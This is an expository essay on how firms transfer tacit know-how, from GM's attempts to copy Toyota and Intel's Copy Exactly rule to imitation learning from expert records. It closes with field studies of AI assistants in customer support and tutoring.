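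GM now had a working example inside its own joint venture. One of its vice-presidents ordered a manager to go there with cameras, photograph "every square inch" and make another plant look the same. The manager thought this was crazy, because nobody can photograph employees' motivation or good relations with a union. Toyota's written work instructions even specified which hand should pick up each bolt, and by the early 1990s researchers had published thorough studies of how the company worked. GM still needed more than two decades to imitate Toyota's practices consistently.

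The andon cord is a good example of what the photographs left out. A Toyota worker who notices a fault pulls the cord to call for help and, if necessary, pulls it again to stop the whole line. Helper and Henderson point out that stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit, and that it was very hard to specify in advance when a worker should do so. Managers had to trust workers' judgement, and workers had to trust that managers would stand by them. Economists call this a relational contract, an agreement that nobody could write out in full or prove in court, and that both sides keep because they expect to go on dealing with each other. GM's managers and assembly workers had a long history of open hostility.

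In *Knowledge Transfer and International Joint Ventures* (2008), the management researcher Andrew Inkpen reports that GM installed andon cords, which workers pull to signal a problem, and error-proofing stations in its own plants. They failed because they work only where teams already exist to respond to them. The first advisers to return from NUMMI, GM's joint venture with Toyota, found nobody ready to hear what they had learned. GM later made progress through trial and error and systematic ways of moving knowledge between plants. It also built new plants around Toyota's methods from the start.

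GM may have been slow to learn from Toyota simply because its managers spent the 1970s attributing Toyota's success to cheap Japanese labour and didn't believe they had anything to learn. Helper and Henderson accept this explanation for the early years, but think it is much weaker for the delay after GM had decided to copy Toyota.

### What holds up transfers inside a firm

Famous cases may be famous because they went badly. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) studied a broader sample of firms' attempts to copy their own best practices from one unit to another. Eight companies took part, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. Szulanski sent separate questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit trying to learn it and an outside observer of the transfer. He received 271 back, covering 122 transfers of 38 practices, such as software development procedures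 and a method of accounting. He told companies to choose practices that needed many people's coordinated effort, and to prefer transfers that had been difficult.

By "stickiness" he meant how much trouble a transfer gave. He measured it by delays, budget overruns and disappointed recipients, and also by the problems people reported at four stages: deciding on the transfer, carrying it out, getting the practice up to speed and making it routine. He then measured nine possible barriers and calculated the weights that made the barriers, taken together, correlate as strongly as possible with the trouble. The correlation was 0.87. The larger the weight, the more that barrier contributed:

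| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recipient lacks the background to absorb the practice | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | 0.34 |
| Distant or laborious relationship between the units | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| Unsupportive organisation | 0.10 |
| Practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| Source does not seem reliable | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| Recipient is poor at keeping new routines going | −0.25 |

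Managers usually blamed failed transfers on jealousy, turf wars and a reluctance to use anything "not invented here". Szulanski concluded that ignorance mattered more than unwillingness. To explain an unexpected negative weight in his results, he suggested that units that are good at keeping routines are also slow to drop old ones.

The evidence for the top three barriers is weaker than the table suggests. Because many people left questions blank, the main calculation used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, although the same three barriers ranked highest when Szulanski reran it with 142. The measures also overlap. One sign of trouble at the first stage was that the source could not easily explain how it got its results. The causal ambiguity questions cover nearly the same thing, so some of the correlation comes from measuring it twice. Szulanski also chose firms that were keen to share their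 practices. If nearly everyone in the sample was fairly willing, motivation was unlikely to show up as a large barrier, even if it is one elsewhere. Abandoned transfers were mostly missing from the sample too.

Szulanski's causal ambiguity scale also combines two different conditions. Some items cover whether people know why an action produces its result, and others cover whether useful manuals exist and describe what people really do. A firm could improve its manuals without understanding any better why its practices work.

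### Copying without understanding

A chip factory puts silicon wafers through a very long sequence of steps, and a small change in one step can spoil the result of another. The usual measure of success is yield, the share of chips that work. Intel, the American chipmaker, used to let engineers improve the equipment and recipes when they moved a process from the development line to a new factory. For one generation of chips, two of the factories took months to catch up, because each in effect relearned what was already known at the one before. For the next generation, a fault delayed a new factory by three months, and the factory took about a year to reach equivalent yields.

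In the 1990s Intel adopted a rule called "Copy Exactly". A new factory had to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them, unless this was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming competitive benefit. Engineers compared the two sites at four points: the gases, temperatures and pressures going into each machine, the result of each step, the test structures on the wafer, and the finished chip. If a measurement differed, they had to find the cause. They were not allowed to compensate by adjusting something else, because that might affect a third thing that nobody was measuring.

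In STVP's talk *Copy Exactly* (2024), Craig Barrett, who later ran the company, recalls that the 21 people at the meeting asked to vote on the idea. He agreed, but told them he had 22 votes. He says the rule "drives a lot of our people nuts" because engineers want to adjust things locally.

By Intel's account, two new factories then matched the development line's yields from the start. When a subtle fault appeared in the chips' metal wiring, engineers had to check only the few places where the sites differed, and within a week they traced it to a typing error in a recipe. Intel was judging its own method and comparing different generations of chips, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Still, the reasoning behind the method fits the other cases well. Fogbank's engineers went wrong because they used cleaner raw material, the kind of sensible improvement that Copy Exactly forbids.

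GM's order to photograph every square inch of a plant could capture only what the plant looked like. Intel copied settings, maintenance, training documents and procedures, had engineers from both sites audit both lines, and kept measuring until the results agreed. Much of what matters in a chip factory is also physical, such as the number of bends in a pipe, so Intel could copy it. GM could not copy workers' fifteen years of experience of stopping the line without being punished.

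Even in chipmaking, moving a process to a new site requires moving people who know how to run it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, recently moved production to Arizona. Its process already worked in Taiwan, but Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) reports that the company couldn't find enough skilled staff to install the equipment and postponed full production from 2024 to 2025. TSMC then did better than many had expected. According to TrendForce's *TSMC's First Plant in Arizona Achieves Early Chip Production Yields* (2024), the head of its American division put the early yield about 4 percentage points above that of comparable plants in Taiwan. An analyst quoted by Awesome Capital (2026) suspects some statistical fiddling in that comparison, but still thinks a competitive yield on such a fast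 schedule is a good sign.

TSMC sent more than 1,000 engineers from Taiwan to Arizona on three-year postings. TrendForce later reported that these postings were ending and that few people in the area had chipmaking experience. If yields hold after the engineers go home, TSMC will have moved the know-how to Arizona. Until then, we can't tell from the yield figure how much of the know-how local staff have acquired and how much still depends on the visiting engineers.

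### Which barriers a model could remove

A model trained on records works rather like Copy Exactly. It reproduces patterns without anyone having to explain them, and it doesn't leave out details because an expert thinks them trivial. That makes it a promising answer to causal ambiguity, provided the details are in the records, just as Intel measured the pipes before copying them. At the appliance company, a model trained on old tickets might learn that agents treat customers with a certain mixer more generously, even if nobody knows why, but it could not learn from a phone call that nobody logged.

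Such a model should also make it easier to find out who knows what. Szulanski came across units that outperformed comparable ones by as much as ten to one, and gaps of two to one were fairly common. A model with access to every site's records could flag that the new support desk is struggling with a fault the old desk has already solved. How much this would help depends on whether people want to use the information. When Collins told the British universities who else was building the laser, none of them arranged a new contact, and when he deliberately passed useful news of one laboratory's progress to another, the second laboratory did nothing with it.

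Models could also draft the missing manuals that account for part of Szulanski's causal ambiguity, and generate the questions for experts that visitors don't think to ask. Once someone has described a detail, it is available to everyone. A laser builder could probably now learn from a language model trained on public text to keep the top lead short. The model could also answer the same question a thousand times, while experts have limited time. One of the laser's inventors travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and requests for talks stopped his development work for a full year. The British government laboratory that helped most of the other laboratories became harder to reach as enquiries piled up.

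Practical skill is harder to transfer. Two of the people Collins interviewed had tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed. A model trained on every document but with no experience of handling equipment is in much the same position as those middlemen. It may be a better adviser, since it can draw on the records of many successful builders at once, but the person it advises must still develop the skill. The largest barrier Szulanski found was the recipient's lack of background, which advice only partly makes up for.

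The company avoids this barrier if the model does the job itself. Nobody at the second support desk then has to learn how the refund agent decides, because the company can run the same model at both desks. A copy of a model's weights is also more exact than Intel's copies of its pipes. But the company can't copy the setting. The second desk may have a different repair shop, customers with other expectations and a manager who has made no truce with anyone over the goodwill budget. Intel dealt with this problem by making the surroundings identical too, including the paint.

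A model also couldn't have given GM's workers the trust they lacked. It might have helped a worker decide when to pull the cord, but she would still have had to trust her supervisor not to punish her for it.

Intel's original factory was also still running, so engineers could compare a copy with it whenever the copy had problems. The appliance company could likewise check its model against the refund agent while she still works there. After she leaves, it could check the model only against cases she had already decided.

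## How can a model learn what nobody wrote down?

The refund agent can't say what made her doubt the customer who wrote on day 33, but the ticket system stores that customer's message with her decision. With enough of these pairs, the company can train a model to predict her decisions from the messages, and it may not need her explanation. If something in the wording sways her, the model can learn to rely on the same wording even if nobody has identified it.

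*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for tacit knowledge in general. Interviews miss what experts can't put into words, but the experts' behaviour still reflects it. The researchers gave a language model tutoring conversations in which a child had made a mistake in mathematics, along with replies from novice and expert tutors. They told the model to write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. Those steps helped new tutors more than the ones experts had described in interviews. The method needs plenty of recorded behaviour and a capable model, and it worked better when the model could choose how many steps to write.

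Learning from examples of expert behavior is called imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, uses "explicit imitation" for cases where the learner has both the situations an expert faced and what she did in them. A ticket log provides both, but two saved versions of a contract show only the text before and after a lawyer worked on it, so a model would have to work out what the lawyer did in between.

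### The objective in symbols

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. The firm chooses the model's parameters so that the expert's actual decisions come out as probable as possible:

θ* = arg max_θ Σᵢ log p_θ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the recorded situation in case i (say, the customer's message and order history), aᵢ is what the expert did, and p_θ(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to that action. The sum runs over all the recorded cases, and "arg max" picks the parameters that make it largest. The formula has no term for the expert's reasons. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that gave the expert's action a probability of 90 per cent has a loss of 0.1 on that case, and a model that gave it 10 per cent has a loss of 2.3. Language models learn to predict the next word in the same way, with the word in place of the action.

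*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives an upper limit on the squared gap between how a model trained this way behaves and how the expert does. The limit halves each time the number of recorded examples doubles. But it holds only if the model could represent the expert's way of deciding, which it may not be able to do if she relies on something that isn't in x.

### Sixty granted, forty refused

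Suppose a loan officer at a small bank receives 100 applications with identical files, showing the same income, debts and amount requested. She phones each applicant, then grants 60 loans and refuses 40. The bank stores the files and her decisions but not the calls.

A model trained on these records cannot tell the 100 applications apart. The sum in the formula becomes 60 log p + 40 log(1 − p), where p is the probability of granting, and it is largest at p = 0.6. The bank must then turn that probability into decisions. If it always takes the likelier answer, it grants all 100 loans and disagrees with the officer 40 times. If it grants 60 per cent at random, it agrees with her when both say yes (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) and when both say no (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), which is 52 per cent of the time. So copying her proportions gives less agreement than granting every loan, which matches her decisions 60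 per cent of the time.

Another thousand identical files wouldn't help. But if the bank transcribes the calls, the applications are no longer identical, and the model can learn what separates the 60 from the 40. Perhaps the applicants she refused were vague about what the money was for. The model still needs a lot of calls to learn this, because in any hundred conversations some irrelevant details will line up with her decisions by chance. A transcript also leaves out tone of voice, which may be what she goes by.

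So a model can capture tacit know-how only if the records contain the cues the expert uses and enough cases to separate those cues from coincidence. The firm must also be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones, or the model will learn blunders as readily as good judgement. Practice has to be fairly stable too. If the appliance company cut its refund window from sixty days to thirty halfway through the log, half the tickets reflect a rule that no longer applies.

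### When a missing cue matters

Drones filming motorway traffic can record every car's position and speed, but not the tail lights that drivers watch on the car ahead. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses this as an example of an expert who sees more than the learner. In the paper's simplified version, the driver always responds correctly to the light and scores 1. In the drone's data, she seems to accelerate half the time for no reason. A model that copies her perfectly from this data also accelerates half the time, but regardless of the light, and scores 0.5.

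Zhang and colleagues prove that cloning is sound when the learner has everything the expert acts on. They also show that it can be sound when a cue is missing, as long as the cue affects only the expert's decision and not the result. Some invented figures for the bank show the difference. Each repaid loan earns 100 and each default costs 300. Of the officer's 60 loans, 54 are repaid. What the bank loses by ignoring the calls depends on what the 40 refused applicants would have done:

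| Policy | If 20 of the 40 would have defaulted | If 4 of the 40 would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Officer, after calls | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Grant all | −400 | 6,000 |
| Grant 60% at random | −240 | 3,600 |
| Refuse all | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, one in ten applicants defaults among both the refused and the accepted, so she learned nothing useful about repayment from the calls. A model that approves 60 per cent of applicants at random earns exactly what she does, although it agrees with her only about half the time, and one that approves everyone earns much more. Agreement with the expert is therefore a poor measure of a model's quality. In the left-hand column the calls are worth 3,600, because without them the bank would do best to refuse everyone.

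A company can test whether its experts use cues that its records lack. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on decisions about 3,617 emergency department patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They paired patients who had identical values on the nine characteristics behind a standard risk score, then checked what would happen if the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge were swapped within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond those nine characteristics, the swaps should remove errors about as often as they add them. Among 1,000 pairs, a swap would have added an error in 42 and removed one in only 2. The doctors were evidently using other information. For example, they could ask a patient about blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

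Yet the same doctors' decisions were right only 55 per cent of the time, because they admitted most patients to be safe. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right 66 per cent of the time and caught 97 per cent of the patients who needed admission, while the doctors caught 99 per cent. So experts can have information that a model lacks and arguably still do worse. Alur and colleagues tested only nine characteristics, and a model with the full hospital notes might have found some of what the doctors used. Admission could also change what happened to a patient afterwards, although a different specialist usually decided on treatment at these hospitals.

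A missing cue is worth recording only if it would change what the firm does. At the bank's prices, lending pays whenever the chance of repayment is above 75 per cent. If the file alone suggests 90 per cent, a call that moves the estimate to 80 or 97 does not change the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, tested this idea on 500 chest X-rays read by five radiologists and an AI classifier. They looked at the cases where a radiologist and the classifier disagreed most. When every correct answer counted equally, the radiologist's reading had no estimated value in 11 per cent of those cases. When correctly clearing a healthy patient counted five times as much as correctly finding a sick one, it had none in 97 per cent, although the radiologists knew just as much.

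A model can sometimes infer a missing cue from other records. If the loan officer asks for a second payslip after a call, that request is in the file and gives a clue about the call. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses the history of a case in this way to infer what the expert saw, and its method outperformed earlier ones in simulated tasks.

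### Rare cases and copied mistakes

Suppose the officer would grant 60 per cent of an unusual kind of request, but the records contain only three such requests. There is a 28 per cent chance that she decided all three the same way, and a model that relies on the counts would then predict that she always grants or always refuses them.

Some situations are rare in a company's data because the expert is good at her job. A capable support agent settles most complaints in two or three messages, so the log has few examples of a customer who is still angry after nine messages. A model that handles the opening messages a little worse will leave more customers angry, and it will have almost no examples of what to do next. The standard remedy is to let the model act, collect the situations it gets into, and ask the expert what she would have done in each, which takes a lot of her time.

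A model may also do better on unfamiliar cases if it learns reasons along with actions. *LeAct* (2026) describes a method for training a model to produce reasoning alongside each of an expert's recorded moves, even though the expert never supplied any. In card and dice games and a block-stacking task, the method matched plain cloning where memorising the expert's moves was enough and clearly beat it where memorising was not.

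Copying also reproduces the expert's mistakes. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a performance ceiling, because even perfect imitation is only as good as the person imitated. That seems too pessimistic when the mistakes are random. Alur and colleagues mention a finding that judges in Louisiana gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. A model trained on the case files would see no football scores, so it would average over the judges' good and bad weeks and might well be more consistent than they are. Consistent mistakes don't average out. If the loan officer always underrates self-employed applicants, the model learns to underrate them too. Some methods give less reliable experts less weight in training, but the firm first has to identify those experts, which requires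 knowing how their decisions turned out.

### The brake light on the dashboard

Adding information can make a model worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One gets a picture of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other gets the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well, but only the model with the covered dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake when the dashboard's brake indicator is lit, but the indicator lights up only after someone brakes.

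Something similar happened in an earlier driving experiment, set in a video game, that de Haan and colleagues cite. A model given the car's recent path predicted demonstration drives kept out of the training better than a model without it. But when the two models drove, the model given the path had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and covered little more than half the distance.

A firm's records are full of information that was created only after a decision was made. A closed refund ticket, for example, may have a return label attached, which the agent prints once she has approved the refund. A model trained on closed tickets can predict her decisions almost perfectly from the label, but it will then refuse every new customer, because no new ticket has one. Somebody would notice that within an hour, but a model's reliance on a subtler clue, such as how long a ticket stayed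 open, could go unnoticed for months. Testing the model on past decisions kept out of its training doesn't expose the problem, since those tickets have labels too. The test has to exclude everything recorded after the agent decided.

de Haan and colleagues' remedy is to treat the expert's real reasons as unknown and search for them. If a ticket has ten fields, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of fields that she might be using. They train one network that can act on any of the sets. Then they choose between sets, either by asking the expert about cases where the sets lead to different answers or by letting the model act and seeing how well it does. Both approaches helped in two simple control tasks. In Atari games only acting and scoring worked, which they put down to agreement with the expert being an imperfect stand-in for playing well.

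The problem persists. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a study of robots, reports that each known instance has needed its own fix and that nobody has shown any of these fixes to work on another instance. It also describes a case in which a model can solve the imitation problem exactly by copying one of its inputs, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut. This complicates the use of case histories, which can help a model guess at an unrecorded phone call but also contain traces of the expert's earlier decisions, the kind of information a model ends up copying.

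### The loans nobody made

The bank can't tell from its records which column of the table it is in, because they don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. He could check the AI system's warnings about loans that officers had approved against the repayment records, but there were no such records for loans that the system would have approved and the officers had refused.

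With the bank's figures, a model that grants all 100 loans would produce between 6 and 46 defaults, and the result would be between a loss of 8,400 and a gain of 7,600. More records of the same kind would not narrow that range, because it depends on how many applicants the officer refused and the model would accept. D'Amour was commenting on work by the statistician Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, who showed that a firm can do better with a randomised trial. If the firm gives officers AI advice on a random selection of cases, it can measure exactly how much the advice improves their decisions. The trial still gives only a range for a model acting alone, but the range is narrower because officers with and without advice approve different people and so reveal different outcomes.

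*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded details, the ones with known outcomes are effectively a random sample. That is plausible if officers differ only in mood, but false if the phone calls affect their decisions.

### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning scores a model's actions by their results and makes high-scoring actions more likely. In the offline version, the scores come from past records and the model tries nothing new. According to *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022), the offline version can beat cloning even when every record comes from an expert, under conditions such as sparse rewards. With sufficiently varied records from mediocre performers, it can also beat a clone trained on expert records, especially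 in long tasks. A firm with few expert agents and many ordinary ones could therefore benefit, provided it recorded how cases ended.

Results can correct copied mistakes. Underrating the self-employed costs the bank money, and the score can reflect that once the bank has lent to some of them. Results also expose shortcuts, because a car that waits for its own brake light to come on before braking will crash. They help much less when cues are missing. If the bank is in the left-hand column, a model that sees only the files would learn to refuse everybody and earn nothing, which is better than losing 400 but well short of the officer's 3,600.

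Scoring old records also doesn't reveal what the refused applicants would have done. To find out, the bank would have to lend to some of them, and it would lose 4,000 if half of those 40 defaulted. An appliance company can afford to grant a few hundred refunds it would normally refuse, but a hospital can't discharge patients to see which of them come back. The score may also measure the wrong thing. If the company rewards its model for refunds avoided this month, the model will learn to refuse too many, and the score won't include the customers who leave next year.

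### Knowledge or a good substitute?

In Ide and Talamàs's account, a model's tacit knowledge differs from a person's in that a firm can apply it on as much computing power as it can pay for. For cases like those in its records, a company has little reason to care whether what the model has learned counts as knowledge. The question starts to matter when circumstances change, because quite different rules can produce the same decisions on past cases.

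The loan officer might readily approve people who work at the local shipyard because she knows that the yard has orders for years ahead. A model trained on her decisions may learn only that shipyard workers get loans. If the yard loses its biggest customer, she hears about it and becomes cautious within days, while the model keeps approving its workers until the defaults reach its training data. Experts can make the same kind of mistake, as did the laser builders who insisted on precisely machined electrodes even though the precision had nothing to do with why their lasers worked.

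A model can get closer to an expert's knowledge by inferring what she is trying to achieve instead of copying what she does, so that it can pursue the same aim in new conditions. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, experts may pursue goals they aren't conscious of, and you can't tell which goals from records of their actions. A bank's log might fit a loan officer trying to avoid defaults just as well as one trying to avoid arguments with her manager.

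A general model has an advantage over a narrow clone because it has been trained on a lot of text about shipyards and cancelled orders, so if it had the right reason and the news, it could draw the right conclusion. It can also write down its reasons, as the models in Cho and colleagues' study and in *LeAct* do, so the officer can correct them. Shown the rule "approve shipyard workers", she might add "while the order book is full", a condition she had never thought to mention. But a reason that fits all her past decisions may not be the one she had. To find out, the bank can make up applications on which the candidate reasons lead to different decisions, such as one from a shipyard worker after the bad news, and ask her what she would do.

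## What do experiments show when models learn from skilled workers' records?

In 2020 a large American software company tried roughly what the appliance company might do with its refund tickets. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer small businesses' technical questions by chat. A supplier fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on the company's past chats, with labels showing how long each one took and whether the agent solved the problem. The supplier gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The tool followed live chats, suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Agents could send, edit or ignore each suggestion.

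Good agents ask more questions before offering a fix and can tell when a customer needs calming down first. With no written rules for these skills, the supplier relied on the model to learn them from the chats, where the agents demonstrate what they might not be able to explain.

### What the support agents gained

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents through about 3 million chats. Trainers could take only a few agents at a time, so people on the same team got the AI tool in different months, and the researchers compared agents who had it with colleagues who did not. Agents with the tool solved 15 per cent more problems an hour, an increase of 0.30 on a base of 1.97. The estimate was higher, at 24 per cent, before the researchers adjusted for differences between agents, because those who got the tool were already solving more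 problems than the rest. Managers chose who went first, so this was not a randomised trial. A pilot in which the company picked about half of some 50 agents at random gave similar results.

Most of the gain was in speed. Chats were 3.7 minutes shorter, down from an average of 43 minutes, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

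The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36 per cent more problems an hour with the tool. The most skilled fifth showed no measurable change in output, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed the best agents' habits on to everybody else, and that the best agents gained nothing because they already had those habits. But the results would look much the same if the tool had given ordinary good advice that every good agent already follows. The phrases it had learned to associate with success included "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", which agents at any company might use.

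The researchers also checked whether low-skill agents came to write more like high-skill ones. Tacit habits can't be listed as phrases to search for, so the researchers used software to convert each agent's messages into a numerical summary of their meaning, then compared the summaries on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The similarity between high-skill and low-skill agents' messages was 0.55 without the tool and 0.61 with it. That is a fair-sized increase, because a high-skill agent's own messages from before and after the tool arrived had a similarity of only 0.67. The low-skill agents' writing also changed more than the high-skill agents' did.

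Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, since customers may have started asking about different things. Both groups were also copying from the same tool, which would make them sound more alike even if its suggestions hadn't come from skilled workers. Some of the change was also an improvement in the agents' English. A language model rated their writing as clearer and more like a native speaker's once they had the tool, and the agents in the Philippines improved the most.

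### When the tool went down

The tool sometimes went down for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it with a load test. These outages let the researchers see how agents performed without the suggestions they had become used to.

When the tool was down, agents still worked faster than they had before they got it. The improvement was small if the outage came a month after an agent started using the tool, but substantial after three months. It appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, not among those who usually ignored them. So some agents had apparently learned from the tool, by seeing how customers reacted to a kind of reply they would not have written themselves.

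Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy. Chats were 15 to 25 per cent shorter during outages and 10 to 15 per cent shorter when the tool was working. It is hard to see why agents would do better without help, so perhaps the chats that came in during outages were easier.

If the agents did learn, know-how passed from the best agents to weaker ones through the chat logs and the model's weights. How the weaker agents could use it depends on what they learned. Learning to ask more questions before offering a fix is general training in Becker's sense, because an agent can use that habit in any other support job.

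The topics of the chats don't help much in deciding whether the model captured tacit know-how. Agents saved the most time, about 14 per cent, on moderately rare questions, compared with about 10 per cent on the most common and 11 per cent on the rarest. Common questions leave little to gain because even a novice can reset a password, and the model has few examples of very rare ones. One of the less common questions was how to deduct child support from an employee's wages. Answering it requires knowledge of American payroll law, which is public, and of which screen to open in the company's software, which is specific to the firm but not tacit.

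### Refunds on Taobao

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised test at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, on work very close to the refund agent's. Alibaba's Taobao marketplace was receiving about 400,000 requests a day for after-sales chats about matters such as returns, refunds and repairs. Engineers fine-tuned models on past service chats and order details to diagnose the customer's problem and propose a solution. The company gave this assistant to some agents, chosen at random, and left others without it. The agents were relatively junior.

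Agents with the assistant identified problems faster, finished chats sooner and got better ratings, but customers were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem. The solutions stayed about the same, perhaps because Taobao had already written most of them down. Agents could search a library of standard replies and procedures with or without the assistant, so there may have been little unwritten know-how about refunds left for a model to add.

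Ratings fell for the top fifth of agents, and more of their customers had to contact the company again. Ni and colleagues found that when these agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and took longer to reply in its later stages. The researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted an effective way of working. If so, part of these agents' skill was in how they handled several chats at once. The logs record every message in those chats, but a tool that suggests text for one chat at a time can't pass on that skill.

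### Rules that experts didn't state

In their study of mathematics tutors, Cho and colleagues compared what a model learned from experts' behaviour with what the experts could say for themselves, which neither support study did. They used 700 online conversations, each ending in a mistake by a child in the first five years of school. An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into three steps: work out what kind of error it is, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is for. Cho and colleagues showed 320 of the conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which inferred eight steps in the main version.

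GPT-4o then replied to 122 new mistakes under different sets of rules. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the overall score was the average of the three.

| Rules given to GPT-4o | Gain over no rules |
|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o without seeing any tutoring | 0.432 |
| Stated by experts in interviews | 0.470 |
| Inferred from experts' replies, limited to three steps | 0.623 |
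| Inferred from experts' replies, any number of steps | 0.716 |

The inferred rules beat the interview rules by 0.246 points on a ten-point scale, a small but statistically significant difference. The rules that GPT-4o wrote from its general training, without seeing any expert replies, did about as well as the interview rules and provided about 60 per cent of the gain that the best rules did. Oddly, the experts' own replies scored about the same as the replies GPT-4o wrote without rules.

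In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote the replies themselves. Those without any rules scored 0.84 points below the experts. The interview rules cut that gap to 0.43 points. The inferred rules removed it, and people who had them scored 0.517 points higher than those with the interview rules. The margin of error was about 0.7 points either way, so this doesn't prove that the novices had become as good as the experts.

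The inferred rules helped mostly with tone. In the first experiment they scored 0.448 points higher than the interview rules on caring and 0.170 higher on usefulness, though the usefulness difference could be due to chance. Among the novices the advantage on caring was 0.818, with no clear difference on usefulness. Tutors following the inferred rules were supposed to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement. About 60 per cent of the replies written under these rules opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40 per cent under the rules that GPT-4o had written unaided.

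The interviewed experts had included "Encourage the student" in their framework as one of about ten possible strategies. The replies also suggested that encouragement deserved its own place at the start. An expert might start that way without thinking it worth mentioning.

GPT-4o did most of the scoring, so any bias in its scores would affect the results. Cho and colleagues had Grok, a model from another company, rescore the replies and got similar results. They also asked eight people with tutoring experience to rate 40 of the replies. The tutors' rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less well on usefulness (0.54), so the scores are less reliable on usefulness, the quality that matters most for learning. No child read any of the replies, and a child might learn more from a blunt reply that GPT-4o marked down.

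Teaching children arithmetic is a general skill, so this experiment can show that a model captured tacit knowledge but not that it captured knowledge a firm could keep to itself. Two further checks in the paper suggest that much of what the model captured was common knowledge. In one, Cho and colleagues replaced the inferred rules with tips from two university web pages on how to correct students in any subject. The replies scored about as well overall and were at least as caring, but they were less useful by 0.40 and 0.60 points, so the experts' conversations contained something about teaching mathematics that the general tips lacked.

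The other check repeated the first experiment with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rules these models wrote without seeing any expert replies did not do measurably worse than the rules they inferred from the replies. The models may already have known how good tutors respond, or they may have seen the data in training. The earlier team published its work in October 2023, just after GPT-4o's training data ends but more than a year before the Claude models' does. Either reason would matter in much the same way to a company hoping to profit from its records, because once know-how has reached public text, the next general model may have it.

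### An assistant with the company's files

*GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* reports a randomised trial of a different kind of tool at a European technology services firm. Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram, Biemann and Puranam studied 316 employees in 42 teams. Some teams got an assistant that drew on the firm's own knowledge, and the others worked as usual. According to HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, the assistant ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o and could look up customer histories, product specifications, past messages and procedures.

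After three months, employees with the assistant were working and exchanging knowledge with more colleagues. HCL Review reports that their working contacts rose by 7.8 people, against 1.1 in the other teams, and their knowledge contacts by 5.2, against 0.8. Technical support staff became more sought after as sources of knowledge than sales staff did, while sales staff had a larger increase in the number of projects they carried out. The paper's revised abstract suggests that the assistant freed up people's time and made each of them more worth consulting. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, an earlier version of the paper, suggested that the assistant acted as a translator between specialists and everyone else. The trial measured the changes reasonably well, but its results don't show which explanation is right.

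In the trial, sales staff with the AI assistant went to the firm's specialist support staff more often. If the firm's files had contained what the specialists knew, the sales staff could have asked the assistant instead. The files may have made it easier to find the right person, or the assistant's partial answers may have prompted better questions. Either way, the trial provides little evidence that the assistant had captured the specialists' know-how.

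The experiment also doesn't show how much the company's files contributed. The teams without the assistant got no AI tool from the experiment, so the result combines the effect of the files with the effect of having GPT-4 draft emails and summarise documents. An assistant with no access to the firm's records might have produced much of the same gain.

### Whose knowledge was it?

Both support studies have this problem too. Agents at the software company and at Alibaba had either a model fine-tuned on their colleagues' chats or no model. No group used the same general model without the company's records.

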